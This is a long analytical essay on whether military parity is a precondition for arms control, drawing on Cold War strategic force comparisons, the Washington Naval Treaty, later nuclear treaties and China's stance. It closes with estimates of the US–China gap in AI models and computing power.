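The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two American missiles. In the State Department study, the Titan carries one 9-megaton warhead and the Poseidon carries ten warheads of 50 kilotons (0.05 megatons) each. The Poseidon has more warheads, but the Titan has more equivalent megatonnage, at 9^(2/3), or about 4.3, compared with 10 × 0.05^(2/3), or about 1.4, for the Poseidon.

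| Measure | One 9-megaton warhead | Ten 50-kiloton warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1 | 1 |
| Warheads | 1 | 10 |
| Megatons | 9 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent megatons | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Equivalent megatons, CIA formula | 3 | 1.4 |
| K factor, Poseidon CEP of 0.25 miles | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| K factor, Poseidon CEP of 0.5 miles | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The Titan has 18 times the explosive power of the Poseidon but only about three times the equivalent megatonnage. The K factors use the CEPs the study expected for 1972, 0.9 nautical miles for the Titan and 0.25 for the Poseidon, and a CIA adjustment that lowers the scores of small warheads. If the Poseidon were half as accurate as expected, the Titan would have the higher K factor.

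A high total score does not mean that any one warhead can destroy a silo. The study estimated that a 50-kiloton warhead had to land within 0.15 miles of a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch. If the CEP was 0.25 miles and misses followed a bell curve, only about one warhead in five would land that close. Three such warheads might destroy the silo. With a CEP of half a mile, even ten would be inadequate by the study's estimate. The Soviet SS-9, with a warhead of 18 to 25 megatons, needed an accuracy of only about a mile.

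### The two arsenals

The table below compares the totals for 1972 and the late 1970s. The launcher figures for 1972 come from the SALT I negotiations and include Soviet launchers under construction. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs that year, so it had roughly as many warheads as launchers. The launcher and warhead figures for the late 1970s come from Friel (2012) and date from the SALT II negotiations. The remaining figures are the State Department study's forecasts for 1972 and 1976.

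| Measure | US, 1972 | USSR, 1972 | US, late 1970s | USSR, late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers, including bombers | 2,160 | 2,548 | over 2,000 | over 2,500 |
| Warheads and bombs | 6,200 (forecast) | about 2,500 | over 10,000 | over 5,000 |
| Megatons | 4,100 (forecast) | over 6,200 (forecast) | 3,700 (forecast) | 9,400–11,500 (forecast) |

The forecasts are only a rough guide, since the same study badly underestimated how many launchers Moscow would build. But it is clear enough that the Soviet Union led in launchers and, by a wide margin, in megatons, while the United States had at least about twice as many warheads.

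The United States lost its lead in megatons partly by choice. It had about 8,500 megatons in 1967 but was retiring old bombers with large bombs and replacing single warheads with several small ones. Much of the Soviet total came from a few hundred very large missiles. At 20 megatons each, the 313 heavy missiles that SALT I allowed would account for 6,260 megatons, but only about 2,300 equivalent megatons.

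The next table shows the year the Soviet Union overtook the United States on each measure, based mostly on figures from the CIA and Santa Fe Corporation.

| Measure | Soviet Union overtook | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM throw-weight | 1967 | Soviet Union |
| Total megatonnage | 1968 or 1969 | Soviet Union |
| ICBM launchers | 1969 or 1970 | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatonnage | By the early 1970s | Soviet Union |
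| All launchers, including bombers | 1972 | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | Roughly level from the early 1970s | Neither |
| Warheads | Not by 1976 | United States |
| Ability to destroy silos | Not by 1976 | United States |

Sources disagree even on the simplest measure, the number of launchers. According to Santa Fe Corporation, the Soviet Union passed the United States in submarine missile launchers in 1973, while the CIA puts it in 1974 or 1975. This is probably because the CIA counted only launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, while Santa Fe Corporation included those on old diesel ones.

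These totals also leave out readiness. The CIA reported that the United States kept about half its missile submarines at sea, while the Soviet Union normally had no more than 15 percent on patrol. With 41 American submarines and 62 Soviet ones, that would be about 20 American boats at sea and at most nine Soviet ones. Soviet planners apparently expected warning of a war, and their guidance equipment may have worn out too quickly for constant use. A count of weapons ready to fire on an ordinary day would therefore favor the United States more than a count of weapons owned.

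### Why SALT counted launchers

SALT counted launchers because each side could see the other's from space. A silo is a large construction project that stays in one place, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a shipyard before it goes to sea. Missiles are much easier to hide, which Santa Fe Corporation gives as one reason to count silos instead.

The number of launchers also limited how many missiles a country could fire at once. Firing usually damaged a silo too badly for quick reuse. Some newer Soviet missiles left the silo before their engines ignited, which reduced the damage, but reloading still took a long time. A submarine had to return to port or meet a supply ship in a protected anchorage to reload. So spare missiles in a warehouse mattered much less than a hidden silo would have.

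The other measures depended on things that satellites could not photograph. American analysts were fairly sure how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but less sure how many of its missiles carried MIRVs or how many warheads each one had. They had to estimate yield and accuracy. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, Paul Nitze, who had represented the Pentagon at SALT, called accuracy "inherently unverifiable". Throw-weight was also uncertain. Nitze thought the new Soviet SS-19 might have up to three times the throw-weight of the SS-11 it replaced, while Air & Space Forces Magazine put it at three to five times.

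Nitze had looked for a compromise between what mattered and what the two sides could check. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of his biography, he wanted to limit each side to 500 ICBM launchers and each missile to a volume of 50 cubic meters. Volume is a reasonable stand-in for throw-weight, because a missile that lifts more usually has to be bigger. But under these limits the Soviet Union would have had to scrap most of its ICBMs, including all its heavy ones. Nitze acknowledged of a similar idea that a limit also has to be negotiable.

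Counting launchers encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile, the kind of diversion Gerard Smith had warned about. The CIA noted that the prospect of long-term limits on launchers had made throw-weight more important, because throw-weight affects how many warheads a missile can carry. Launchers were the easiest unit for the two governments to verify, but the number of launchers was becoming a worse guide to what their forces could do.

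### Was the Soviet lead in throw-weight usable?

Nitze feared that it soon would be. In the mid-1970s Air & Space Forces Magazine put the throw-weight of the Soviet ICBM force at 6 to 7 million pounds and expected it to reach 10 to 12 million. Friel's figures imply a throw-weight of about 2,000 pounds per Minuteman, or about 2 million pounds for all 1,000.

Nitze asked what each side would have left after a Soviet first strike, rather than simply assuming that the side with more throw-weight would win. In an illustrative example, the Soviet Union uses 2.4 million pounds of throw-weight to attack 1,200 silos and other fixed targets, 3 million to destroy bombers as they try to escape, and 1.5 million to attack 100 areas of sea where it has roughly located submarines. These attacks use 6.9 million pounds in total. If the Soviet Union had 15 million pounds, the highest figure he discussed, it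 would still have more than half in reserve.

The American president would then have to decide whether to retaliate with the surviving submarine missiles, which could destroy Soviet cities but were nearly useless against silos. If he did, the Soviet reserve could destroy American cities in return. Nitze thought Soviet leaders could benefit from this war without fighting it. He expected that if both governments believed the United States would fare worse, Washington would back down in a crisis and Moscow could take more risks in places such as the Middle East. *The Nitze Scenario*, the next chapter of the biography, adds that he saw Soviet civil defense as evidence that Moscow did not consider nuclear war unthinkable.

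Paul Warnke, another former Pentagon official, thought the competition was senseless. In a 1975 article he compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other and getting nowhere. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), written by his grandson, explains that he considered numerical leads cosmetic. In his view, nuclear weapons could offset the other side's weapons, but neither side could exploit them for military or political gain. Henry Kissinger had expressed a similar doubt about superiority in 1974, asking "What do you do with it?" Warnke proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programs and continue to hold back if Moscow did the same.

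Warnke was answering the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had used declassified estimates to show that Washington had repeatedly underestimated the Soviet build-up. Wohlstetter argued that there was no race, because the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while American strategic spending declined. Warnke did not dispute the data but denied that they mattered, so better counting could not have settled the argument. The two men were not simply divided over whether to support arms control, since a defender of Wohlstetter, in a reply published by the Arms Control Association, quotes him as favoring reductions to "equal lower totals".

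The critics had the stronger military case. Nitze's example depends on the Soviet Union finding submarines at sea, which he admitted was difficult. If half of the 31 Poseidon submarines were on patrol, they carried about 2,500 warheads, each of which could severely damage a city for about a mile around. A Soviet leader who attacked would have had to risk his country's survival on the US president not using them. The attack might also have gone wrong, because the explosion of one warhead can destroy or deflect others arriving nearby. The CIA noted that analysts had only recently begun to appreciate this problem.

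Nitze's comparison also made the gap look larger than it was because it counted only missiles. When the CIA added bomber payloads, the two sides were roughly equal. Nitze knew this, and his proposal for equal throw-weight included an allowance for bombers. But bombers had to survive a first strike and get through Soviet air defenses, so a pound of bombs was not obviously worth as much as a pound of missile warheads.

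Later evidence supports part of Nitze's warning. By December 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981), the Soviet Union had more than four ICBM warheads for every American silo, and the silos were becoming less secure. But planners still expected about 75 percent of the B-52s to reach their targets, and almost nothing could stop the submarine missiles. Some predictions were also too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than three times the roughly 4,200 implied by a ratio of four to one.

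Political effects are harder to rule out. The State Department study judged that perceptions of the balance probably mattered more in international relations than the balance itself. If allies believed the Soviet Union was ahead, they might give in to it more often, even if the lead was useless in a war. Warnke's argument doesn't really deal with this possibility. But the possibility also makes Nitze's position awkward, because American officials who kept announcing a dangerous Soviet lead could help create the perception they feared.

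Nitze's cheapest remedy shows that equality and safety are different goals. He suggested putting a new missile with perhaps four times the throw-weight of the Minuteman III into the existing silos. He said this would preserve "the reality and appearance of parity" but not necessarily stability in a crisis. The new missiles would be as exposed as the old ones and would threaten more Soviet silos, so each side would have more to gain by striking first.

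### Parity when the measures disagree

Nitze and his critics disagreed more about the future than about the present. He wrote that nobody disputed that the two sides had rough parity in 1969, 1972 and 1974, although the Soviet Union had led in ICBM throw-weight since 1967. Kissinger later wrote in Time that by 1973 Moscow had parity in launchers and superiority in throw-weight. Neither man thought a lead on one measure ended parity. Nitze was alarmed instead by the new family of missiles that Moscow was about to deploy.

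Rough parity in this sense is a political judgment that neither side can use its leads, but the facts limit when that judgment is plausible. In the mid-1960s the United States led by a wide margin on every simple measure, so calling the forces equal would have been plainly false. By 1976 each side led on some measures, and officials had to decide which leads mattered and whether one could make up for another. No formula could decide this, because the answer depended on what each government thought the other would do in a crisis.

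The claim that arms control needs parity is hard to test, because someone who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that fits. The Soviet Union reached parity in ICBM throw-weight before it agreed to talks in 1968, and in total launchers around the time it signed SALT I. It was far behind in warheads when it signed both SALT agreements.

The Pentagon's test, whether each side could retaliate after a first strike, avoids much of this trouble because it does not require the two forces to be similar. But the result depends on how much damage counts as unacceptable. If the threshold is the death of 20 percent of the population, as American planners assumed in 1967, the Soviet Union passed the test between early 1965 and late 1967. If it is the 40 percent they had assumed in 1961–62, the Soviet Union passed only around the end of 1967, about six months before it agreed to talk.

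## Have states agreed to limits without parity?

States have agreed to unequal limits more than once, so the strict version of the parity claim is false. The best counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited Japan to three fifths of the American battleship tonnage and required both countries to scrap ships. The more modest version holds if it accounts for both how far behind the weaker side is and what that side expects to happen without an agreement.

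### The Washington Naval Treaty

The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), then the most important weapons at sea. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, HM Stationery Office, 1924). The limits forced the countries to cut their building plans. The United States could keep 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. They had to scrap almost all the others, including unfinished ones, and with few exceptions they could start no new ones for ten years.

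Japan had reason to fear a building race. When the talks began, it had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 percent of the economic output, according to the online encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. In exchange for accepting the lower ratio, Japan also received an American and British pledge not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases from which to challenge it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The pledge covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii.

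A defender of the strict version could answer that the United States would have found it hard to use its lead near Japan without those bases, so the two navies were roughly equal where it mattered. This argument has some merit, but many Japanese naval officers disagreed. They had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and considered 60 percent too little to defend the country.

The limits held for more than a decade. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), argued that Japan left because the groups that took control of the country in the early 1930s would not accept inferiority, and not because the disparity in itself destroyed the arrangement. An unequal treaty may therefore be easier to sign than to keep, since every new government inherits the grievance. The treaty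 also did not limit the number of cruisers, and the United States and Britain competed in those instead for much of the 1920s.

### Three nuclear agreements

The Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, when the United States had three or four ICBMs for each Soviet one. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It is a weak counterexample because it did not lock in the Soviet disadvantage. Both sides could keep building missiles and testing warheads underground, and the United States alone conducted several hundred more underground tests. Within about a year, with the gap still similar, Moscow rejected an American proposal for a freeze, which would have prevented it from catching up. The two proposals also differed on inspection, so their effect on the gap may not fully explain why Moscow accepted one and rejected the other.

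The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is unequal by design. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, while every other member promises never to acquire any. Ten years earlier, Huntington had noticed that the superpowers had a common interest in keeping "fourth powers" out of the nuclear club. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered the treaty its main achievement of the Johnson years. The agency's history of the last stage of the talks lists nine "problem countries": Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. All of them eventually joined except India and Israel.

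The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries sometimes accept permanent inferiority. It is weaker evidence about how two rivals bargain with each other, because many members' main rival was a neighbor under the same ban, and several members had American protection. India, which never joined, faced a rival in China, which the treaty allowed to keep its weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union, which was ahead, destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, leaving both with none. But the two countries were unequal only in this category, and by then their nuclear forces were roughly equal overall. The history also gives some support to the modest version of the parity claim. Reagan first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles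 in 1981, before any of the new American ones had reached Europe, and Moscow refused. It agreed only after the United States had deployed some of its own.

Inspection is another explanation for the change. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that both sides came to see the first American plan, for inspections anywhere at any time, as too dangerous to their secrets. In the second round of talks, American officials proposed inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably also helped. In a new book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader can make arms control possible (summarized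 by New Books Network, 2026).

### China's refusal

China is the best current example of a country that refuses nuclear limits because it is behind, or at least gives that as its reason. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420 (Vesti.az, *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении*, 2026). The United States therefore has about eight times as many as China, although its total includes retired warheads. In October 2026 Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, called it unfair to expect China to take on the same obligations as the other two countries. China has long used this argument to stay out of the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026).

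China's position may have softened slightly since. On 19 November Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but agreed on no limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. The United States would then have 3,042 warheads to China's 620, still almost five to one. If Trump described the request accurately, China wants a smaller gap but does not insist on parity.

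A freeze without such a cut would be much less attractive to China. Daryl Kimball proposes such a freeze for all five official nuclear powers in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He hopes it would make later cuts easier to negotiate, but it would hold China at about an eighth of the American total while China is still expanding its arsenal.

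Inferiority is probably not China's only reason. With 620 warheads, China can very likely retaliate after a first strike, so by the Pentagon's definition it may already have parity. It last met the United States for arms control talks in November 2023, and declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Secrecy also matters, because a country with a small nuclear force finds it harder to allow monitoring and stay secure, as Weisiger observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. He is writing about South Asia and the Middle East, but the point applies to China as it did to the Soviet Union in 1964.

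Parity does not guarantee an agreement. Russia and the United States have nuclear arsenals of similar size, yet New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, expired in 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his secretary of state called for a new approach that includes China. So parity between two countries may no longer be enough once one of them worries about a third.

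### Why countries argue about the ratio

Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that governments must agree on the ratio of their arms before they can disarm. He thought they could rarely do so while their underlying quarrel continued, because they want weapons to compete for power. He made a related argument in a 1960 lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*, but thought the superpowers might still reach a balance if both had forces that could survive an attack.

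The Washington conference supports his view. Two months before the naval treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan had promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific. SALT I fits less well because the superpowers signed it while still on opposite sides in Vietnam.

Huntington found that in earlier arms races the leader offered to keep the current ratio of arms, a pattern that Cold War freeze proposals later followed. Between 1905 and 1912, Britain, which was ahead, made nearly all the proposals for an Anglo-German naval agreement. The Germans saw them as Britain's attempt to end the competition "at the moment of its own greatest preponderance". Huntington concluded that most disarmament proposals were simply moves in the arms race.

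But he also found that some of the most stable balances in history were unequal. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, the French navy was about two thirds as strong as the British. In 1787 the two countries agreed not to enlarge their navies, although they were at war again by 1793.

Huntington thought an agreement depended less on equal forces than on equal costs. Argentina and Chile limited their navies in 1902 because their naval race was straining both treasuries. Russia proposed limits at the Hague conference of 1899 largely because its finances were troubled. A German delegate replied that his country was growing richer and its people were not "crushed beneath the weight" of military spending.

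### When would both sides accept a freeze?

In an illustration with invented numbers, two countries share 100 points of military strength, and a freeze would let each keep its present share. Without a freeze they race, which leaves each worse off by the equivalent of 10 points. The laggard accepts a freeze if its present share is no more than 10 points below its expected share after a race. The leader accepts if the laggard's present share is no more than 10 points above that expected share.

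| Laggard's share now | Expected share after racing | Least the laggard accepts | Most the leader concedes | Response to a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 60 | Laggard refuses |
| 45 | 50 | 40 | 60 | Both accept |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 35 | Both accept |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 | Leader refuses |

In three of the four rows the leader is ahead by four to one, but the result is different each time. A laggard that expects to reach 50 points by racing would net 40, so it rejects a freeze that would leave it with 20. If it expects to reach only 25, racing would net 15, so it prefers the freeze. If it expects to fall to 5, it would accept the freeze, but the leader would refuse because it would net 85 by racing and only 80 under the freeze. War on the Rocks raises a similar possibility that an AI race would offer little basis for restraint if it might produce a lasting monopoly.

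Japan in 1921 was closer to this last case, since it could not have kept up with American shipyards. The United States accepted limits anyway, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for a race. If the leader lost 20 points from racing instead of 10, it would concede up to 25 and accept the freeze in the last row.

In the first row, any limit that gave the laggard between 40 and 60 points would still be better for both countries than racing. To reach such a limit, the leader would have to cut its forces or let the laggard build. The Soviet Union's proposals of the early 1960s would have cut the leader's forces, and SALT I in effect let the laggard build.

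Huntington's essay also suggests that a laggard will expect to catch up when a new technology appears. He thought a lead in numbers usually lasts, because it reflects resources and determination, while a lead in technology is soon lost. Each new weapon lets the competition start again. In 1852 Britain had 73 large sailing warships to France's 45, but by 1858 each had 29 of the new steam-powered kind. France could not keep up, and by 1861 Britain led 53 to 35. So the hope of catching up through new technology may be enough to make a laggard refuse a freeze, even if that hope proves wrong.

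The illustration assumes that both countries expect the same future. If the laggard expects to reach 50 but the leader expects the laggard to reach only 25, the laggard demands at least 40 and the leader offers at most 35. No ratio then satisfies both, although each is acting sensibly given its beliefs.

It also leaves out cheating. A laggard with 45 points would accept a freeze that both sides obeyed. If it expected to lose 10 of those points to secret cheating by the leader, the freeze would be worth 35 and it would refuse.

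Shared dangers have the opposite effect. Suppose each country considers the risk of accidental war in an unlimited race as bad as losing 25 points. Racing is then worth 15 instead of 40 to the laggard in the first row, so it prefers a freeze worth 20. A large enough shared danger can therefore outweigh a large gap, provided both governments believe the danger is real.

### Promises and inspections

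Even a ratio that suits both sides today may not suit them later. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why this can prevent a bargain. A rising country may promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. The declining country may then prefer to act while it is ahead. Robert Powell later showed that this commitment problem is worst when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a conflict.

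Arms control can solve the problem if weapons are shifting the balance, because limiting them stops the shift. It helps much less if the laggard is rising through economic growth, which a ceiling on warships or missiles does not restrict.

A limit also has to be verifiable. Coe and Vaynman model a country that may arm secretly and another that watches it. If we ignore the small discount for delay, an agreement deters cheating when:

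[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, which the watching country can use to reward compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the program. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 3, and τ must be at least 22 percent. If the weapon were twice as valuable, τ would have to be at least 67 percent.

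Inspectors can make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn things that would help in a war. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. This problem explains why the major powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and only intrusive inspections would have detected the switch.

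Coe and Vaynman's model does not require parity. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, because that is cheaper than racing. This seriously challenges the parity claim, and it is consistent with the first row of the illustration, which leaves room for an agreement at a different ratio. They argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed because satellites had improved. But satellites alone do not explain why Moscow ignored the American offer of March 1967, which already relied on them.

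The size of the gap also affects how dangerous inspections are. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level" and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this. A large gap can therefore prevent an agreement even if monitoring is the immediate obstacle.

Domestic politics can rule out a ratio as well, as the Senate's reaction to the unequal ceilings of SALT I showed.

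### Which version survives?

States have agreed to limits without parity, so parity is not a strict precondition for arms control. Japan accepted a lower ceiling on warships that forced it to scrap some of its own, and most of the world has accepted a permanent ban on nuclear weapons that exempts five countries. One could argue that Japan had parity in its own waters, but then parity means little more than a balance the weaker side could tolerate.

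The record better supports a weaker claim, that parity makes limits easier to reach. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze when it was far behind, China still does not accept limits, and the Soviet Union gave up its lead in intermediate-range missiles only after the United States had deployed some of its own. But a small gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. A country that is far behind may accept limits if it expects the gap to grow, and two equal countries may fail to agree if one expects to pull ahead or if they cannot monitor each other. There are too few cases to tell how much of the pattern is due to parity and how much to inspection, cost or a change of leaders.

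It remains unclear whether a state that is behind really wants parity or only pretends to. Japan did eventually reject its lower naval ratio, but only after twelve years and a change in who controlled the country. China has not yet had to choose whether to stop building, because the United States has not offered a large enough cut in return.

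## How large is the US–China gap in AI, and by which measure?

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones on the market, depending on the test. The United States had seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in models held roughly steady during the year, while the gap in computing power widened.

### How far behind the models are

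Most careful estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so the comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December, the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

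A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. Customers could already pay to use Kimi on 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). It was 52 days behind then, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. The same model on the same index was therefore between under two months and just over three months behind, depending on the date used.

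The choice of test matters more. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, 2.2 months behind on a general index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the two performed like closed models four to seven months older.

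Private benchmarks tend to show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, and its questions can leak into training data by accident. This is probably the best reason to think the three-month estimate is too low.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. His estimate came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro. He and Raschka therefore measured different skills in different Chinese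 models, and their results don't really conflict.

AISI has since tested Kimi's hacking ability on three simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Going by release dates, Kimi was four or five months behind.

The highest estimates come from policy writers and have the least support. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wrote in spring 2026 that China was eight months behind. He led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, so he may know things the public doesn't, but his essay doesn't explain the number. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, gives a gap of six to nine months and doesn't explain its estimate either.

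| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4–5 (from release dates) |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| McGuire, spring 2026 | China and the United States, no method given | 8 |
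| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading labs in both countries, no method given | 6–9 |

### Models that the labs have not released

The estimates based on tests all start from the day a closed model became public, but its developer had the model earlier. Raschka says that the labs may have reached these scores sooner with private models. AISI likewise notes that the Anthropic model it tested was not the company's most capable. The actual lag is:

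actual lag = public lag + time the American lab held its model back − time the Chinese lab held its model back

The true gap is larger than the gap between public releases if American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do. For example, if the public lag is three months, and the American lab held its model back for four months and the Chinese lab for one, the actual lag is six months. American labs probably do wait longer, because a lab at the frontier has more reason to worry about what a new model might let hackers do, and a lab that is behind gains customers by releasing quickly. But nobody has published the waiting times for both sides.

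A lag in months also doesn't show how much progress the leader makes each month. One sign of faster progress is a faster fall in pretraining loss, a measure, taken before the later stages of training, of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a four-month lag covers as much improvement in loss as 28 months did at the old one. Loss is not the same as ability, but the gap in what the models can do could still grow while the lag in months stays the same.

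### Is the model gap closing?

The gap narrowed quickly in 2025 and has changed little since. The widest gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?* is almost ten months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026, the site put the gap at two to three and a half months. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and its December tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same.

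Two other series show opposite trends. In Raschka's figures, the lag of leading Chinese models at launch shrinks from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rise from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Neither change is large enough to mean much. Comparisons over long periods are also unreliable because models become too capable for the tests to measure. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, uses different benchmarks for different periods.

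The Chinese labs' progress was also uneven. From late July to late October 2026, they released only small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap on one Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. Measuring the gap in early October would have led to a very different conclusion from measuring it three weeks later.

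### Who has the chips

Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips went. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, a ratio of about seven to one in favor of the United States. Wang also gives seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one.

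China's position looks better when measured by the number of chips. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, China has 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the performance, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Even the performance figure may overstate China's position, because Epoch AI has found that newer chips can outperform older ones by much more when running models than their raw speed suggests.

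This gap is widening. In the first half of 2026 the United States acquired 78 percent of new computing power, compared with 72 percent over the whole period. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so recent purchases quickly outweigh older ones. Even if the ratio stayed at seven to one, the absolute difference would keep growing.

McGuire estimates that in 2026 China itself will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. If American firms supply nearly all the rest of the world's chips, that is about 2 percent of global output, a fifth of the share that has been going to China. Most of China's computing power would then depend on foreign chips. McGuire wants tighter export controls, so a low figure supports his argument, and his essay doesn't show how he arrived at it.

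### What the export rules let through

American export controls determine much of what China can buy. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. The seller must show, among other things, that American customers have enough chips. The rule in the Federal Register also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment, and buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

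The American share of new computing power rose during the first six months of the policy, so the licenses did not visibly narrow the gap. Chinese companies may have ordered few of the H200s that the licenses allowed them to buy, but heavy buying by American companies could also explain the rise.

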